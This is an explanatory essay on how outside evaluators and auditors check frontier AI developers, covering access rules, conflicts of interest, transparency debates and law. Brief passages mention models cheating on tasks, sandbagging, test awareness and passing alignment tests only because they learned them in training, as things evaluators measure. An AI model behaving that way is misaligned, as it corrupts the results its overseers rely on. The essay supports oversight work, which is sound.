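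Apollo Research proposes a parity rule for deciding how much access is enough. Outside evaluators would get the equivalent of whatever access the company's own testers had used, unless the company could show that they didn't need it. For example, Anthropic's outside evaluators would be able to steer Mythos Preview away from awareness of tests, because Anthropic did so itself. The rule is simple and seems reasonable, but a company could avoid sharing a method by never using it, and so might inspect its own models less.

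### Proposals for what outsiders should do

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, divides third-party assessments by purpose. Some confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or checking whether its conclusions follow. Others test a safety claim using methods the evaluators choose themselves. The rest supplement the developer's staff, for example by providing biologists to design tests.

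This division is useful to anyone reading a system card, because a card might thank ten outside organisations even if most of them supplied expertise and none checked the company's conclusions. Confirmation has limits too. The Forum acknowledges that reviewers who work from documents learn how safeguards are meant to work, which may differ from how they actually work.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives an example of outsiders checking a developer's own tests. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this work, so OpenAI asked them to review it instead. It changed its method in response to some of their suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

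*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is more ambitious. It calls for auditors to examine the whole company, including its security and how it makes safety decisions, and to give each audit one of four assurance levels:

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline |
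| 2 | Risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its word | Proposed near-term goal for the leading companies |
| 3 | More of the same, with fewer assumptions left unchecked | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not significantly deceived them | Not yet feasible |

The last row means that no audit today can rule out serious deception by the company. The proposal would also have findings expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, such as when the company changes the model. Its many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know the work well but whose employers could gain business or influence if companies adopted the proposal.

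OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) covers how to run and report a test. It recommends that evaluators state whether they are measuring a model's best performance, testing its safeguards or comparing it with other models, because each purpose requires a different setup. It also recommends that they report the software, budget and number of attempts, and how they checked for problems such as cheating and sandbagging.

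Two of its examples show how much these details matter. When the UK AI Security Institute gave models ten times as much text to work with on a hacking test, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest amount tested, so the results were lower bounds on what the models could do. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers excluded the tasks where the model had cheated, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

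This is good advice for companies too, since they often publish their own test scores without such details. OpenAI also asks evaluators who measure its models' abilities to run at least one baseline with Codex, its own agent software. That should help to show what the models can do, but it is less neutral than the other requests because it makes the company's product part of an independent test. The guidance leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, where they most need an agreed method.

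### Money, access and friendships

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. Google DeepMind pays its evaluators for their time. Keeping pay independent of results avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still want the next contract. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and desks.

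In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each say they expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture makes money by helping organisations adopt AI, so it could lose business if its findings frightened clients. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

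Evaluators who take no money still depend on the company for access. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require evaluators to get written approval before they publish. The contract terms are confidential, as are the outputs of unreleased models, even those the evaluator produced. METR has accepted similar conditions from Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

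A company's power to choose its evaluators can distort the evidence even if every evaluator reports honestly. Suppose half of all evaluators are strict and half are lenient. Each year a company drops 30% of its strict evaluators and 10% of its lenient ones, then picks replacements at random. The strict share of its evaluators will eventually fall from a half to a quarter. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

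People also move between AI developers and outside evaluators. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. That experience is valuable, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The auditing proposal calls for a waiting period before people move in either direction, and OpenAI lists conflict-of-interest disclosures and waiting periods among the rules for its own pilot.

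Critics also say that evaluators and safety-minded company staff belong to the same circle. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes a strong interest in AI risk. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works in the same research centre as some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify people with such ties.

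These social ties could bias a report in either direction. Friendship might make an evaluator gentler, while a shared belief that AI could cause a catastrophe might make them more alarmed. The most likely problem may be that evaluators and developers overlook the same dangers, since people who read the same essays tend to test for the same things. Bringing in outsiders such as Accenture would help with that, but it would replace social ties with commercial ones.

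Evaluators have mostly responded by disclosing more. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, and will document its working conditions according to a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo Research has secured the right to explain its limitations publicly. METR has also published criticisms of Anthropic's reports, which is evidence that it doesn't simply do what the company wants.

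Disclosure doesn't resolve Gyges's concern that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. A company could reduce this worry by signing a long contract with its evaluators that doesn't let it end the arrangement over an unwelcome finding.

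### Whether access is enough

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states its main point in its title. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, similarly says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

The most developed argument is in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing. Accountants can check a company's profits because they broadly agree on how to measure profit, but researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies' claims on the subject are too vague to verify or disprove. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that the model learned to pass them in training.

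Anthropic's figures for test awareness in Mythos Preview varied widely depending on what the researchers counted, so an auditor with full access could confirm every figure and still not know whether the model was too aware of tests for its results to be trusted.

Cotra therefore wants outsiders to investigate open questions, as scientists do, and to publish as much of the evidence as they can. Companies could then copy safety methods that work, since they learn about their rivals' methods mainly from what those rivals publish. Independent scientists could join the debate about standards. Readers could judge whether an evaluator was careful or just friendly to the company, which is perhaps the best available answer to doubts about METR's independence.

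This conflicts with *Frontier AI Auditing*, which holds that many details should stay confidential and that experts should report trustworthy conclusions instead. The public then has to trust the auditor's judgement on questions that experts disagree about. But publishing the evidence exposes commercial secrets, and a company that expects this may grant less access. Cotra accepts that transparency will be incomplete. For example, METR's report on the Hugging Face attack explained its methods but didn't include its prompts or code.

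Her argument is weaker against audits of simpler claims. An auditor doesn't need a theory of AI motives to find out which version of a model a company tested, whether it left out bad results, or whether a monitoring system was running on a given day. Many of the reporting problems described earlier are like this, and an auditor could start on them now, while researchers work out how to measure the risk of losing control.

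### What the law requires

European rules are the strictest about who must do the testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must have qualified, independent outsiders assess their models for the most serious risks. A company is exempt if it has shown that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Companies must also give evaluators enough time and resources, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission.

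The rules on access are less clear. The Code lists activations, gradients, full written reasoning and model versions with the fewest safeguards as examples of adequate access. The Future of Life Institute's summary applies that list to outside evaluators, whereas Apollo Research describes it as covering a company's in-house testers. Charnock and colleagues find that the Code requires only "appropriate" access for outsiders and doesn't define the term. Apollo wants official guidelines to settle the matter. Until then, a company could plausibly claim to comply while giving outsiders only a chat interface.

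California's Senate Bill 53, as passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks, but it doesn't require them to use third parties. OpenAI's framework is called the *Frontier Governance Framework*. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to make audits mandatory, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

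Anthropic says that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge is not a law. The federal government also has a framework for deciding which leading models companies can release. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, writes that almost nobody knows what it contains, even after a lawsuit produced 132 pages of records. Apollo Research suggests that the government could instead use provisions in the 2026 defence authorisation act to set access standards for models it buys.

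The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, includes a licensing scheme that would give some outside evaluators their own legal status. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
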